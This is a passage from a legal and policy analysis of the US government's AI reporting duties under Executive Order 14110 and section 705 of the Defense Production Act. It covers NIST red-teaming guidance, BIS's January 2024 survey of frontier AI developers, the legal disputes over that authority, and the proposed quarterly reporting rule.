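Some people working with NIST told Wired that the agency lacked the money or expertise to produce adequate red-teaming guidelines by the 26 July 2024 deadline.

NIST finalised three other documents that day, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the guidance that cited the order's red-teaming paragraph as its basis, came out only as a first draft, with comments open until 9 September.

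The Institute released its second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. It invited comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of that consultation and lists no final version.

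NIST's guidance probably never replaced the list of four areas. In September 2024, when BIS explained what the government needed to know, it listed the same four areas and again referred to testing "that the company has conducted", so it evidently did not think the July 2024 draft had ended the first period. A company could have argued that the draft was enough, because the four areas applied only "prior to the development of guidance", which does not clearly mean final guidance, and the White House had announced that agencies had completed their 270-day tasks.

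If NIST had finished its guidance in time, the reports would probably have become more informative about misuse. The second draft advises developers to get the best performance they can from a model during testing, by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning it, since an attacker could do the same. It also advises them to compare the red team's skills, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. This comparison makes a result much more informative, because a failed attack by two generalists over an afternoon is poor evidence that a model is safe.

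But the draft covers only deliberate misuse and expressly excludes accidental harms. Self-replication does not require a malicious user, so it fits poorly into such guidance. Replacing the list with the draft could have improved the evidence on weapons and hacking but weakened the requirement to report on self-replication.

### The category that BIS added

In the notice accompanying its proposed rule, BIS listed four kinds of information that it said section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates". The first three correspond to clauses (A), (B) and (C). The fourth, a category the order does not contain, is "other information" about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks of concern to national security.

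It looks like a drafting mistake, because BIS refers to the developers' duties as "obligations 1–3" in the next paragraph. BIS also left out the reference to NIST's guidance, both in its summary of clause (C) and in the text of the draft regulation.

| | Order, before NIST guidance | Order, after NIST guidance | BIS's draft regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team results owed | Any testing the company "has conducted" in the four areas | "Relevant" testing based on the guidance | "Relevant" testing |
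| What makes a test relevant | The four areas | NIST's guidance | Not stated |
| Other safety information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Results due before release | No | No | No |

The addition of "other information" mattered because it would have let BIS ask about deception, chemical weapons, predicted abilities or emergency shutdown, none of which the order's reporting clauses expressly covered. However, BIS could have asked about these even without the addition, because the draft regulation also says that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

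BIS had a good case for asking about these things and could have presented the fourth category as its own proposal. Attributing it to the order may have discouraged objections. BIS told commenters that section 4.2(a) dictated much of the required information, so a company reading the notice could have concluded that this category was not open to change.

### How much detail the results should include

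Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified what "results" meant. A company might have sent a thousand pages of transcripts or one sentence stating that its red team had found no significant risk. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that governments need "up-to-date and reliable information" to respond to new risks, but a one-sentence summary would give officials little way to judge whether the information was reliable. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, concludes that model reporting requirements should probably be quite specific.

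The Future of Life Institute made the most detailed proposal. It asked BIS to require an anonymous profile of each evaluator, giving their field, years of experience, earlier red-teaming work, professional certifications, type of employer and any conflicts of interest. It worried that testers who know little about biology could fail to draw out a dangerous ability and so create a false sense of security. Testers with a financial stake in the model might also have a reason to test less thoroughly.

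It also wanted companies to submit anomalous results and all the raw data, including what the testers typed and what the model produced. Companies usually report an average, which can hide the worst cases. The Institute gave the example of 100 biology experts who get, on average, 10% more help towards a biological weapon from a model than from other methods. Ten of them might have got 20% more help and another ten none. The average is accurate, but someone planning an attack would care about what the ten most successful experts achieved.

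The same example shows why the size of the red team matters. If the company had hired only five of those 100 experts, chosen at random, there would be about a 58% chance that none of them belonged to the successful ten. In that case, even complete raw data from the five would not reveal the problem. BIS would have needed to know how many people had tested the model, and how skilled they were, before it could put much trust in a result that showed no problems.

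Collecting every detail of red-team tests would carry risks. Transcripts from a successful test on biological weapons might contain usable instructions, and a government archive of such transcripts from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. In its draft, the AI Safety Institute asks developers to document the red team's composition and expertise but only a "high-level summary" of its results. It suggests that companies might share the most sensitive details only with the appropriate national security authorities.

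Companies would also have objected to losing commercial secrets. At a U.S. House hearing, one member complained that the order already made developers hand over "highly sensitive proprietary data, like testing results". Since no developer had to test, a demand for every transcript might have led some to test less.

Outliers can also mislead. The Institute warns in its draft that simple early tests may suggest a dangerous ability that more rigorous testing does not confirm. An official who read one alarming transcript without knowing how many other attempts had failed could overestimate the danger as easily as one who saw only an average could miss it.

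The Future of Life Institute suggested that companies unable to share raw data report the range and distribution of the results instead. BIS should have made this the normal rule, together with evaluator profiles and a description of the method. Officials would have learned that ten experts got 20%, but would not have received the instructions that helped them. The Defense Production Act also lets the government inspect a company's records, so BIS could have left the transcripts with the developer and sent qualified people to read them when a result looked worrying.

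## The legal authority and the dispute over it

A president can give orders to federal agencies, but generally needs authority from Congress to make a private company hand over its test results. Biden based the developers' duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. Critics said he was using a law about producing goods to regulate software. The Act's wording supports Biden more than most of these critics admitted, but it supports some of the required reports much better than others.

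### The Act's three working titles

Three of the Act's seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

Under Title I, the president can make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. In 2022 Biden used this power to make suppliers of infant formula ingredients fill formula makers' orders first. Under Title III, the president can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million in Title III funding for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

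Title VII contains definitions and separate powers. It lets the president block certain foreign takeovers, arrange agreements between companies that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and demand information from businesses.

Titles I and III were of little use to Biden because he was not trying to buy AI models or pay for more of them. Title I also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That finding would have been hard to make about AI models in 2023. Section 705, the part of Title VII that deals with information, has no scarcity condition.

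### Section 705 and the chain of delegation

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect a company's records and premises. The Act allows this for two purposes, which Mehra (2025) quotes in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The first is "the enforcement or administration of this Act", for which the president may collect whatever is "necessary or appropriate". The second is industry studies "assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. BIS relied on the industry-study clause, as it does for its other surveys.

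The Act gives these powers to the president. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, delegated much of this authority to the heads of departments, who could delegate it further. Within Commerce, BIS was responsible for the industry studies and already had regulations for mandatory surveys. Biden's order therefore relied on a power Commerce already held, directing the department to use it on a new industry and "on an ongoing basis".

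Before using section 705, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second requirement was easy to meet for AI because no agency was systematically collecting plans for large training runs.

### Penalties and confidentiality

Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The prison term is more serious, since it could apply to an executive who decided to withhold a report. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

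Because a developer had to act "wilfully" to be guilty, it would have been difficult to convict one that stayed below the compute threshold by using a defensible counting method that BIS disliked.

Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information a company hands over if the president considers it confidential or the company has requested confidential treatment. The president can lift this protection by determining that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report.

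A developer could therefore protect a report from disclosure by asking. But the confidentiality rule would not compensate a company whose secrets leaked, and its penalty for officials would not stop hackers. Commenters later raised the same worry about hackers in response to the quarterly reporting rule. The confidentiality rule also kept the public from learning much. Someone who wanted to know whether a model had failed a biological weapons test would still have depended on the developer to publish the result.

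### The government's argument

BIS made the case for using the Act in its September 2024 notice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Industries essential to national defense already use AI. Makers of military equipment use it to improve accuracy and manoeuvrability, makers of signals intelligence devices use it to remove noise, and cybersecurity companies use it to detect attacks faster.
2. The defense industry will probably need dual-use foundation models too, so the government must be ready to ensure that American companies can supply them. It can't judge whether to step in without knowing who is developing these models and what kinds they are.
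3. A defense company cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, so the government needs to know how developers have tested their models and what they found.
4. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, so the government needs to know how developers protect it.
5. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so the government needs to know about its dangerous abilities.

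The argument is strongest for questions about planned training runs and security against tampering. These are much like the questions BIS would naturally ask in a study of shipbuilders, such as which yards could build a warship, what they planned to build next and whether a saboteur could shut them down.

Reliability is also a reasonable subject for an industry study, but the order's four test areas were poorly chosen for it. None of them measured how often a model made mistakes, which would matter to an air force that wanted to use one to plan repairs.

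BIS therefore had to justify most of the red-team reports by its concern about hostile use, the justification with the weakest connection to the industry-study clause. A report that a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen describes a threat the industry has created, but it is little help in judging what the industry can supply to the armed forces.

BIS had a better answer in the Act's definition of "national defense", which includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under that definition, an industry that supports national defense must do more than make weapons. A hospital network or power company might use the same model that an attacker could use against it, and officials would struggle to judge whether the model was suitable for such users without knowing what it could do. This reading is plausible, though a court could have found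 it strained when applied to the biological tests.

The "other information" category that BIS added to its draft would have been even harder to defend, because officials could have used it to ask about almost any risk, including some with no obvious connection to the industrial base.

### Objections from the Act's text and history

Mehra's brief makes the most detailed case against the order. She argues that the president cannot add to the subjects Congress listed in the definition of national defense, such as military and energy production, stockpiling and space. She also argues that the president's discretion over information is limited, because it serves the "enforcement or administration" of an Act meant to ensure that critical goods are available.

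Mehra's second argument is that the government had previously used the Act when it wanted something tangible, whereas Biden's AI order sought what she calls "abstract knowledge". Presidents Truman and Eisenhower used the Act to prioritise defense contracts and expand industry. Gerald Ford used it for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Jimmy Carter for synthetic fuels and Ronald Reagan for rare earth minerals and microelectronics. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump and Biden used it for vaccines, and Trump also used it for ventilators and masks. The AI industry also had no shortage of products. By her figures, the AI market had more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order.

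Mehra also suspects that the government wanted the information mainly to prepare future regulation. If so, Biden was using a production law to begin regulating an industry that Congress had not chosen to regulate.

This last point is fair, because the White House presented the duties as a safety measure, not as a study of military supply. A judge who compared Biden's remarks at the signing with BIS's notice might have suspected that officials came up with the industrial reasons afterwards.

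But Mehra's textual argument has a serious gap. She quotes the industry-study clause and then argues almost entirely about the clause on enforcement and administration. An industry study is meant to produce "abstract knowledge" about what an industry can do, and it need not lead to a contract or a stockpile.

Mehra also looks for the order's purposes in the wrong place, quoting passages about bias, fraud, workers and the labelling of AI content from the general policy statements at the start. Section 4.2 gives its own purpose, which is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Biden's lawyers evidently wrote that sentence with the Act in mind. The stated purpose may not have been the real motive, but Mehra should have addressed it.

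Mehra's historical argument has the same problem. Her examples are mostly about Titles I and III, where one would expect cases involving pipelines and ventilators. Commerce's surveys are a better comparison, and some covered security as well as supply. In 2011, for instance, Commerce made telecommunications companies list foreign-made equipment in their networks and report suspicious hardware. The AI duties were still unusual because they were continuous and covered dangers to people outside the industry, but they departed much less from past practice than Mehra suggests.

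Her claim that the Act addresses active crises or foreseeable emergencies is hard to reconcile with its text. She quotes the Act's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

Others object more broadly to how the Act's use has expanded. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to favour particular industries. The complaint has some force, but Congress itself did much of the expanding. It added energy production to the Act's definition of national defense in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

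### Whether the duties raised a "major question"

Mehra's brief also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authority from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political significance. She relies on *West Virginia v. EPA*, a Supreme Court case about the Environmental Protection Agency, and argues that judges might extend its reasoning from agency rules to executive orders.

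Mehra cites the cost of preparing disclosures and possible delays to new products as evidence of economic significance, but concedes that dollar figures are not readily available. She cites the 694 AI bills that legislators introduced across 45 states in 2024 as evidence of political significance. The economic argument is weak because BIS estimated that the duties fell on at most 15 large companies. The political argument is better because whether and how to regulate advanced AI was plainly a contested national question, though requiring reports from a few companies resolves only a small part of it.

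Mehra accepts that a president could use the Act for AI in other ways. She would require a specific threat, measures tied to tangible defense needs, and a clear connection, or "nexus", between the order and national defense. She draws the nexus requirement from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about President Clinton's order on federal contractors, although the court struck that order down because it conflicted with labour law.

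Her examples of lawful measures undercut her case. One is "requiring developers to evaluate and train their AI models" to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. That would go further than section 4.2, which didn't tell developers how to train their models and probably didn't require them to test anything. She also thinks courts would probably defer to a Trump order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, she objects largely to the reasons Biden gave, and he could have met much of her objection by rewriting a few paragraphs.

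Mehra expected courts to be more lenient where a president's own powers over foreign affairs are involved. That expectation now looks less safe. In February 2026, Rozenshtein noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Supreme Court had recently used the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A president who cites foreign threats to justify an AI reporting order can't count on that justification to protect the order in court.

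### The dispute in Congress

Two House subcommittees discussed the matter within days of each other in March 2024. The first hearing, on 12 March, was about renewing the Act. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer, reviewed recent uses of the Act and called the AI reporting duties more controversial than Biden's support for making medicines in the United States (transcript in House Committee on Financial Services, *Mission Critical*, 2024). He wanted the Act's priority to be ensuring that American industry could meet the challenge from China.

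One witness, former Assistant Secretary of Defense Jeffrey Nadaner, complained of "promiscuous growth in the definition of national defense", but he supported renewing the Act with reforms and mentioned computing infrastructure among the things Title III money might support. Joyce Beatty, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, took a broader view in her opening statement, saying that national defense "looks different today than it did 70 years ago". She was defending the Act's use for the pandemic and clean energy and did not mention AI, but her argument applies to it, because an Act limited to the industries of 1950 would be of little use in a modern war.

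The second hearing, on 21 March, was titled "White House Overreach on AI". Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired it, invited three critics of the order from free-market organisations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that Biden had taken a law meant to encourage production and used it to restrain innovation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also objected that the Act was about production. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued more from policy, preferring the light-touch approach the government had taken to the early internet.

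Thierer's point would be a strong argument against a licensing system. It is weaker against a reporting duty, which takes staff time and might make a company more cautious but does not stop it from doing anything.

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and the remaining witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order against the charge of overreach. The order's best legal defence, however, was section 705 itself, because good reasons for wanting the reports could not settle whether Congress had authorised them.

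The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured reporting, wanted Congress to authorise the duties explicitly. This was the soundest position in the debate, because a statute written for AI could have covered biological tests and deception without having to tie them to the industrial base, set a penalty big enough to matter to large companies, and survived a change of president.

If Biden had waited for Congress to legislate, the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably have arrived before a law did. Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress, of which only a handful had become law, mostly as parts of larger bills that promoted research.

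### The compelled-speech objection

Another objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A company could argue that having to write about the dangers of its own product is compelled speech.

A federal appeals court supported this argument somewhat in August 2024, when it upheld an injunction in *NetChoice v. Bonta* against part of a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. Those reports were for state officials, not the public, so BIS could not have relied on confidentiality alone to defeat a similar challenge.

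The California law required businesses to give opinions about the effects of content on children. Most of section 4.2 concerned facts, such as a cluster's location, who held a model's weights and the results of a company's tests. Governments routinely require businesses to report facts, in documents such as tax returns and accident reports, and a court that prohibited this would make much ordinary regulation impossible. The objection would have been stronger against some additions outsiders proposed, such as predictions of what a future model might be able to do.

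### Demanding information and compelling supply

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the Pentagon to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind and called that "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII.

Under section 705, the government could have made Anthropic describe Claude, its safeguards and its test results, but Anthropic would have kept control of the model and its terms of sale. Under Title I, the government can require companies to fill its orders first, which is routine in defense buying. It can also require a company to accept a contract and can allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary.

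Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first is for the existing model without the contractual restrictions, and the two sides would have argued over whether this was the same product on different terms. The second is for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, which looks much more like ordering a new product. The Act does not clearly authorise the government to order something a company doesn't make. Forced retraining would also raise a harder First Amendment question than reporting does, because courts have not settled whether a developer's choices in training a model are protected expression.

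As Rozenshtein points out, Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But it did little to support the Pentagon's larger claim, because the power to require information about what a company can produce does not include authority to direct its production.

### No court ruling, and an Act close to expiry

No court ruled on whether section 705 authorised the AI reporting duties. No developer appears to have sued while the order was in force, and Trump's revocation left nothing to challenge. Companies had little reason to sue. The best-known developers had already made similar promises voluntarily, and a lawsuit would have drawn attention to whatever they were refusing to report.

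If a company had sued, the most likely result was probably a partial win for the government. A court could have upheld the questions about training, clusters and security as an industry study, but struck out or narrowed those about misuse.

The legal authority has since become precarious. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, and later to 30 September 2026.

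The Act did not lapse again on that date, because section 2004 of H.R. 6500, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved its expiry to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). On 5 December the Act therefore had six days left.

Section 705 would expire with most of the Defense Production Act. It is not among the four sections that the Congressional Research Service lists as having no expiry date, which include those on foreign takeovers and on voluntary agreements between companies. After a lapse, the government could still help AI developers make an agreement to share information, but it could not use section 705 to compel a developer that refused to join.

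Even if Trump had kept Biden's order and BIS had finished its quarterly reporting rule, the 2025 lapse would have left the government without the power to compel reports for several weeks that autumn, probably just as those for the third quarter came due.

A longer renewal is before Congress. The House Committee on Financial Services approved H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, by 41 votes to none in April 2026. The bill would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would make it easier to justify questions about biological weapons. But in August, the Congressional Research Service reported that the Senate had no companion bill.

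While section 705 remains in force, a president could order Commerce to survey AI developers again without a new AI law. The companies could then raise the objections that nobody tested in court the first time.

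## The January 2024 survey and what the government received

BIS seems to have used section 705 on AI developers only once while the order was in force, when it sent them a mandatory survey in January 2024. The Biden administration later said that companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters. None of the answers appears to have become public, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from that administration.

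### Sending the survey

BIS stated in the Federal Register that it sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey at Stanford the same day, but Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that Commerce planned to send the requests soon. Raimondo told Reuters that companies would get 30 days to answer and that she would treat a refusal as "a red flag". BIS's date is probably right, since it could check its own records, and Reuters may have relied on an interview from before the survey went out.

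Answers to a survey sent on 26 January would have been due on 25 February. So when the White House announced on 29 January that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, it meant that BIS had asked the questions, not that companies had answered them. This was easy to miss because the announcement's item on developers didn't mention a survey. As late as September 2024, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) told clients that the January claim now appeared to refer to a survey.

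Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI looked for public evidence behind these early claims. The White House said agencies had completed all 21 of the order's tasks due within 90 days. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as fully implemented, rated eight as in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. It rated the developers' reporting duty as in progress and noted that Commerce had revealed nothing about what companies had provided. That rating depended heavily on Raimondo's own remarks. Stanford HAI's tracker of the order's tasks recorded no further conclusive evidence by 31 May, three months after the answers were due.

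### The questionnaire

No copy of the questionnaire seems to have become public, but BIS's paperwork helps explain how it met a 90-day deadline. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. Approval for a single survey can take a long time, but BIS already had a number, 0694-0119, that covered its industry surveys in general and came with a faster review.

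The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied to extend that approval in 2025. Its application, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys BIS had conducted since the previous extension, along with others on flu vaccines and older types of computer chip. This is the best evidence outside the Biden administration's own statements that the survey took place, because Trump had revoked the order by then and BIS had no obvious reason to exaggerate what it had done under Biden. But the application gives only the survey's title, not its questions or the number of responses.

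It does describe how BIS usually runs a survey. Companies receive a signed letter and a form, typically in Excel, made up mostly of drop-down menus and tick boxes. The form takes 11 hours on average to fill in. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and estimates for one year ahead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes a sample survey in its regulations. A form like that would work well for collecting the location and speed of a computing cluster, but poorly for red-team results, because a tick box can't show what the testers tried or how close they came to getting dangerous help from the model. The sample comes with a warning that there is no set template, so BIS may have written something quite different for AI developers.

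The survey presumably covered the subjects listed in section 4.2(a), though its exact questions are harder to infer. BIS said it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". Bullock's article for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), likewise describes the information as similar to what the later quarterly reports would have contained.

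BIS sent the survey only to companies it had identified as current or likely developers. This left out organisations that owned a large cluster but built no models, although the order covered them too. It also left out any developers BIS did not know about. Section 4.2 told Commerce to require reports, so a company that never received the survey could have argued that Commerce had not yet required it to report.

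Raimondo had described at Stanford a report every time a company trained a new model, which a single survey could not achieve. BIS said in its notice that the quarterly reports would include any "additions, updates, or changes" since the survey, which suggests that companies had not been sending updates in the meantime. A training run first planned in the spring of 2024 may therefore have gone unreported. BIS would have learned from the survey about Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, only if BIS had surveyed xAI and xAI had already been planning the model that winter.

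### What officials said they had received

On 30 October 2024, the White House said companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) used the same sentence on the same day. The two should count as one statement, though it is slightly more credible because the department that received the reports also made it.

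The statement does not mention who held the companies' model weights or how the companies protected those weights, which a clause of section 4.2 covered. Officials may have left this out to keep the sentence short, but as a result the administration's main public account of the reports gives no evidence that any company answered the security questions.

BIS's September notice is somewhat better evidence that companies replied. It refers to companies that "completed the survey", and an agency has more reason to be careful in a legal notice than in an anniversary press release. It also describes how the quarterly rule would treat companies that had submitted "complete information", which leaves open whether others had sent incomplete answers.

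BIS did not publish a response rate. To estimate costs in its 2025 application, it assumed that 75% of companies would answer its surveys, even though answering is compulsory. The rate was probably higher among leading AI developers, because they had legal departments to handle the forms and had already promised the White House to share some safety information.

At least several large developers, then, likely answered the survey. Officials would have been foolish to invent replies, because any company that had received the survey could have exposed the lie. No company appears to have disputed the October statement, though none seems to have confirmed it either. According to Bullock, Anthropic and OpenAI both commented on the proposed quarterly rule without objecting to mandatory reporting in principle, but they might well have said the same if they had never received the survey.

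The evidence that companies answered fully is much weaker. A developer could have answered every question and still left out a test with embarrassing results, and officials have not said whether anyone checked the answers against other information.

### Which models the red-team results described

The claim about red-team results is hard to reconcile with the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* cited a Congressional Research Service report suggesting that the threshold was slightly above the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use. If companies had to report results only for models above it, they should have had almost no results to report.

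Clusters raise a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire computing capacity in 2023 was only about enough for one cluster at the order's threshold. BIS later estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds, and the lower limit of zero would be strange if even one company had reported a cluster that clearly qualified. BIS may have been counting only companies that exceeded both thresholds, or the staff who wrote the estimate may not have used the survey answers.

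A simpler explanation is that companies may have reported clusters that were large by the standards of early 2024 but too slow to meet the order's definition. The October statement allows for this because it refers to clusters "capable of such training", not to clusters above the threshold. A cluster well below the threshold could still finish a run of 10^26 operations within a year.

Planned training runs could meet the thresholds much more easily than existing models could. A company preparing in February 2024 for a run above 10^26 operations would have had something to report even if it had never trained a model that large. Wired suggested that the government might be the first to know when OpenAI began work on GPT-5. Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have said whether the survey revealed such a plan.

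The red-team results that companies reported most likely covered existing models below the threshold. A company could have received the survey because of a model it was planning, then reported tests of the model it was already selling. The order's wording allows this, because its interim sentence on "any red-team testing" does not specify which models it covers.

Section 4.2(b) counts against this reading, because it directed Commerce to apply the temporary reporting requirements to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But BIS could also rely on Section 705, which has no compute threshold, so it could have asked about GPT-4 or any other model if that helped it understand the industry.

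Other explanations are possible but less convincing. Companies might have tested unfinished versions of larger models, though the order covered "developed" ones. The results might have come from biological models, which had a much lower threshold, but BIS said in September that it would cover those in a separate survey. Some companies may have sent BIS results after the survey closed, which the October statement doesn't rule out because it gives no dates.

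A company that wrote "we have conducted no tests in this area", or attached a safety report it had already published, would arguably have notified Commerce about its results. BIS may have received mostly responses like these, and the October statement would still be accurate.

If the results did concern existing models, they came too late to warn the government before release. They could still have given BIS a baseline for judging the next generation, though probably a rough one. Carrier Management reported in January 2024 that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. If two developers reported that their models gave different amounts of help with biological weapons, the difference might have come from the tests rather than the models.

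### Who read the answers and what followed

Officials do not appear to have named the companies that BIS surveyed. In a public records request titled *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) asked for everything companies had sent under section 4.2 and named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The names are plausible, but the request is not evidence that those companies filed anything. Holmes sent the request to NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and the request's public page shows no released records. BIS would probably not have released any either, because section 705 protects confidential answers.

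An earlier lawsuit, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), could not have produced the survey answers either. It concerned a request for the department's records on section 4.2, which Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, filed on 10 January, before BIS had sent the survey.

Raimondo appeared at a budget hearing in June 2024, four months after the reports were due, which gave members of Congress a good opportunity to ask about them. In the exchange quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Republican Jay Obernolte asked why a law meant for wartime supply was the right authority. Raimondo answered that the modern equivalents of tanks and missiles included AI, data centres and drones. Neither discussed what companies had reported.

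A few days later, in a letter to Raimondo published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz warned that some officials who "may be in receipt of" companies' sensitive data had close ties to the leading AI companies. One of his examples was Paul Christiano of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, who had led a team at OpenAI. Cruz gave no evidence that Christiano had seen any of the reports, and his detailed questions were about staffing.

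The concern was reasonable, since any developer would value a competitor's training plans. But few people outside the industry could judge a red-team result, so excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company might have left the reports with officials who could not interpret them. It would have been better to publish a list of who had access and set rules on conflicts of interest.

No official seems to have confirmed that BIS sent the red-team results to the AI Safety Institute, though the Institute was an obvious recipient. By October 2024 the Institute had signed voluntary testing agreements with two leading developers and, according to the Commerce Department, had completed tests of a new model before its release. If officials knew about a model's dangerous abilities that autumn, they may have learned of them through these agreements.

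The only public action clearly connected to the survey is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal for quarterly reporting. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the January collection a "pilot survey" but did not say what BIS had learned from it. The formal notice argued for the rule without citing any findings from the survey. BIS should have published at least the number of companies that had replied and the number planning a training run above the threshold. Those figures would have revealed no trade secrets and would have helped commenters judge whether the rule was worth having.

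BIS normally produces a final report 12 to 18 months after the formal request for a survey. Counting from the day Biden signed the order, the report on frontier AI would have been due between late October 2024 and late April 2025. Trump revoked the order about halfway through that period. In its 2025 application, BIS says it offers companies the public version of its final reports on request, but no public version of this one seems to have appeared, and BIS may never have written it.

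## The quarterly reporting rule proposed in September 2024

BIS sent its January 2024 survey only once, and only to companies it had already identified. On 11 September 2024 it proposed adding section 702.7 to its survey regulations, which would have required companies to report to BIS every quarter without waiting for a survey. According to *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), a guide to the proposal by the law firm Winston & Strawn, companies had to report under the existing regulations only if BIS sent them a survey.

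### Who had to file

BIS used the term "covered U.S. persons" for the US citizens, residents and organisations described earlier, including the organisations' foreign branches. The proposal required them to file only if they were carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. An applicable activity was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the reporting threshold.

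Winston & Strawn noticed that BIS's definition did not mention subsidiaries. A foreign branch is part of its parent company, but a subsidiary formed in Ireland is a separate company under Irish law. An American developer could therefore have argued that it did not have to report a run by its Irish subsidiary. The definition was also unclear about foreign companies operating in the United States. It covered any "person (individual)" located there, which would include the people working at a foreign company's data centre in Texas but seems to leave out the company itself. A final rule would have needed to address both cases explicitly.

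The firm also worried about BIS's definition of "knowledge", which was borrowed from export controls and includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. But the draft section uses the word only in the definition, so the definition would have had no effect unless BIS added a clause that used the word.

### The procedure

A company with something to report would have gone through these steps:

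1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, it emails BIS a notice of its applicable activities, including any planned for the next six months. The April notice covers plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If BIS finds the notice or the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit. BIS can repeat this step until nothing is missing.
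4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to reply, though it can ask for an extension.
5. For the seven quarters after a notice, a company with no applicable activities emails BIS each quarter to affirm this. After seven affirmations in a row, it can stay silent until it has something to report.

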